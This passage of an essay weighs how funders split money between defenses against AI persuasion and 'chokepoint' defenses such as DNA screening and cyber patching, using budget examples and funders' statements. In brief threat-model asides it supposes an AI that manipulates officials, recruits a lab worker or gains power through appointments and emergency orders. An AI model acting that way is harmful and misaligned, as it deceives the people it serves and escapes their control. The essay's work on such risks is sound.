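Information resilience may be a general resource of this kind, since an engineer who resists manipulation also helps protect a model's parameters from theft. Suppose, very generously, that each dollar spent on persuasion defenses cut the risk on the chokepoint routes by the same percentage as the risk on the persuasion route. The budget at which persuasion defenses start to receive money would fall only from $248 million to $220 million, so they would still get nothing from a $200 million budget. Every dollar above $220 million would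 go to them, and their share of a $500 million budget would rise from 40 to 56 percent.

The example also assumes that a field can use any amount of money at once. EA Funds argues that organizations are the scarce resource, because only organizations can hire people and run projects. Suppose groups working on persuasion could use only $50 million of the $500 million this year. If the other $450 million went to chokepoints, the last dollar spent there would remove less than a sixth as much risk as another usable dollar for persuasion would. The funder would do better to save some of the money or help start organizations that could use it next year.

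### How funders explain their priorities

Zaremba writes that the OpenAI Foundation chose its four areas because they combine "large, near-term risks and immediate impact". Those criteria favor chokepoint defenses, because a software patch works as soon as a hospital installs it, while a new fact-checking service may need years to earn people's trust. They would also exclude AI persuasion if the foundation considered catastrophic persuasion a distant risk, though Zaremba doesn't say that it did.

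Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that the whole field needs more money. It estimates that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety and security in 2024. It also estimates that outside donors who ask for Coefficient's advice can typically find grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of Good Ventures, Coefficient's main funding partner. Coefficient published both estimates while appealing for donors. Only the second concerns marginal returns, and neither is specific to persuasion.

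Coefficient also admits that it was slow to act on the idea that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety research. It was glad that a smaller fund had already moved into the area. If the largest funder can misjudge returns in its main field, it can presumably also misjudge them in a field that gets much less of its attention.

The two programs closest to information resilience had other purposes. Coefficient Giving justified its call for reasoning tools mainly as a way to improve high-stakes decisions, especially about catastrophic risks, not as a defense against manipulation. Its Forecasting Fund, now closed, had a similar aim.

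EA Funds will support biosecurity work only where AI is involved, because it currently sees fewer opportunities in the rest of the field and has little expertise there. Those are good reasons for one fund to stay out, but a specialist might still find excellent projects. In their statements, none of these funders compares the value of spending another dollar on persuasion defenses with that of spending it on a chokepoint defense.

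### The case for more money

**So little money goes to countering AI manipulation that cheap, useful projects probably remain undone.** *Position: AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security* describes research on AI's effects on human thinking as ad hoc and fragmented. In an article published by the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Professor Vincent Ginis draws a comparison with cyber defense, where Anthropic's Project Glasswing offers $100 million. Anthropic's Mythos Preview learned to hack through general improvements in coding and reasoning, without being trained specifically for it, and Ginis argues that the same logic applies to persuasion. If he is right, a developer could build a dangerously persuasive model without intending to.

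But a small budget doesn't prove that the next dollar would do much good. Other funders may have found little worth funding. The Glasswing comparison also has limits, since persuasion defenders have no similar use for access to a powerful model. The neglect argument is more convincing for shared research tools, such as a standard test of manipulation, because many groups would benefit but no single one has much reason to pay for them.

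**The US government has closed much of its own program.** The Brennan Center warned that the cuts left elections more vulnerable to foreign influence. But a private funder who recreated the closed offices would get a poor defense against AI, because most of them looked for foreign governments. Funding the canceled research grants would be a better start. The researchers may still have staff, data and half-finished studies, which would ease the shortage of organizations, although some of the teams have probably dispersed. Replacing the grants might also be cheap, since the first wave of cancellations took back at most about $30 million.

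**Better judgment could reduce the risk on every route.** Lukas Finnveden argues this in his project list for Forethought and gives reasons to start early. An institution that hopes to advise governments in a crisis needs time to build a reputation. Agreeing on fair methods may be easier now, while nobody knows which side an AI's analysis will favor in each dispute. And once people let personal assistants filter what they read, some may ask them to filter out views they dislike, and never hear the case against their own.

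Finnveden thinks one of the best counterarguments is that AI will help solve these problems later. He doubts the help will come in time, because AI systems may become dangerous before they become good advisers. The worked example raises another objection, since even a large benefit to other routes didn't justify spending on persuasion defenses when the budget was small. Finnveden's argument also supports tools for reasoning more than it supports searching for covert campaigns.

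**AI safety budgets are growing fast.** Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion this year. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, with much of the early money going to the transition to advanced AI. In the worked example, this growth is the best argument for persuasion defenses, because once the cheap chokepoint work is funded, most of each new dollar goes to persuasion.

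The growth in funding may not reach either kind of defense, since most of the field's money goes to shared safety spending. It may also come faster than anyone can use it. EA Funds says that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens, and that more people would try to found organizations if early money were more reliable. The prospect of bigger budgets is therefore a good reason to make small grants now, but a weaker one to announce a $100 million program.

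**Persuasion defenses have political allies.** Jacob Steinhardt's *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, a forum post from May 2026, notes that child-safety advocates were the main group that blocked a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in the United States. He expects them to also support independent tests of AI models, and thinks the same tests and institutions would often protect adults. This is plausible for tests of long conversations with chatbots. But child-safety groups may prefer age limits or parental controls, which would not protect a cabinet minister who trusts a misleading assistant.

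### The case for the present division

**Nobody has shown that the defenses work.** Daniel Kokotajlo doubted in 2020 that anyone could do much about persuasion tools, and the problem is still hard. Steinhardt wants researchers to measure a model's short-term effects with simulated people and its long-term effects with large studies of volunteers. Commenters on his post questioned whether realistic simulations were feasible and whether many people would join a study that might expose them to delusions. One pointed out that a good simulation of how AI affects people would also help anyone trying to manipulate them.

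Another participant replied that an unscrupulous company could already experiment on its own users, so simulations would mainly help outside evaluators, who have no users to experiment on. To study long-term effects, researchers could pay a random group of people to stop using AI and measure how they change, as was done in a study of Facebook users. This may soon become harder if few people are willing or able to avoid AI.

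Uncertainty about what works is a better reason to fund tests than to avoid the field. In the worked example, a funder with $200 million gives persuasion defenses nothing if c is $400 million, but about $45 million if c is $100 million. Moving $5 million from chokepoint work to a study of which value is right would raise risk by about half a point. A conclusive study would be worth funding if the chance that c is $100 million were better than about one in six. Real studies are seldom conclusive, so the chance would have to be higher, but $5 million is still a small part of the budget.

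One of Finnveden's ideas would be fairly easy to test. Researchers would train an AI system to point out arguments that are persuasive whether or not their conclusions are true. They could give the system to half of the volunteers in a study and see whether that half made fewer mistakes on questions with known answers. This would show whether the tool helps against a single bad argument, but not whether it protects people from an adviser they have trusted for years.

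**There may be few strong proposals.** EA Funds believes the whole field lacks organizations that could use a large sum, and persuasion is a small part of the field. Coefficient scaled back its call for reasoning tools, although it didn't say the proposals were weak. Any shortage of proposals is partly due to a shortage of funders, because few people will spend months developing a plan if the only dedicated program has closed. Small programs can help. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a participant reported that several projects from the Future of Life Foundation's 2025 fellowship were continuing, some with the foundation's support.

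**Work on manipulation attracts political attack.** American officials justified most of their cuts as protecting free speech, and a private project could also be accused of threatening it. A participant in the discussion on Forethought's newsletter thought developers could find and fix bias as they went. A reader answered that even if an AI reasoning tool were perfectly fair, half the public might still see it as left-wing and the other half as right-wing. The reader suggested building a separate model with fully public training data.

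A funder can reduce the risk by paying for work that adds information instead of removing it, as the free-speech group FIRE does with its grants for AI that presents counterarguments. A conservative donor might also achieve more than Coefficient Giving could with the same grant. Coefficient says that policy groups benefit from donors who suit their politics, and that some conservative groups doing useful work on AI may not be a good fit for Good Ventures.

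**Other people already pay for information resilience**, which weakens the case that it is underfunded. Kokotajlo made a version of this argument when he noted how many people were worrying about filter bubbles, and foundations have since pledged hundreds of millions of dollars to local news. But the argument also applies to chokepoints, probably more strongly. Banks and cloud companies protect their networks because a break-in costs them money, which is why Zaremba directs the OpenAI Foundation's cyber grants to institutions that can't afford to do the same. People may never notice that a chatbot is subtly misleading them, so neither they nor the chatbot company has the same reason to pay for protection.

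**Alignment research may protect people from manipulation better than any defense outside the models.** Beth Barnes thought in 2021 that protecting people from manipulation would depend on progress in alignment. But an obedient model can still manipulate people for a government or a campaign. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought AI's benefits depended primarily on solving alignment, and that he and his colleagues now see alignment as only one part of the problem. The foundation still chose biology and networks ahead of manipulation when it looked for defenses outside the models.

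**Chokepoints stop some attacks that begin with persuasion.** A laboratory worker recruited by an AI still has to buy DNA. But an AI or a leader could gain power through appointments, contracts and emergency orders, none of which involve a DNA supplier. The budget split therefore depends on how much of the persuasion risk chokepoints can stop. If they can stop 15 of the example's 25 points of persuasion risk, and the funder moves those points to the chokepoint side, persuasion's share of a $500 million budget falls from 40 to 23 percent.

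### Questions to answer before moving money

1. **What would the next $1 million buy on each side?** At the price implied by CISA's planned cuts, it would pay for about 12 penetration tests. It would also pay for 40 first grants of $25,000 to people with ideas for resisting AI manipulation. A funder who can't name the utilities or the people isn't ready to compare the returns.

2. **How much are others already spending on the same work?** This means asking Coefficient how much of its biosecurity money pays for synthesis screening, and asking AI developers how many people they employ to study manipulation. Credits should count only to the extent that they lead to repairs.

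3. **Which attacker is the defense meant to stop?** A program that looks for foreign accounts won't catch an AI that writes privately to officials. The funder should also ask whether the attacker could easily switch to another route, and whether the attack would have to pass a chokepoint before it caused a catastrophe.

4. **What result would show that the defense works?** For a reasoning tool, it could be fewer mistakes by volunteers when an AI is trying to mislead them. The funder should choose the measure and the date before making the grant, and decide what result would end the funding.

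5. **Can anyone use the money this year?** If the answer is no, a few small grants to possible founders may be better than a large call for proposals.

6. **Is this the right funder?** A donor's politics can help or harm a project on manipulation. Coefficient says that many of its top grantees want to get only a minority of their money from any single source, so a dollar from another donor can sometimes unlock about a dollar from Good Ventures. In other cases, a new grant might simply let an existing funder spend its money elsewhere.
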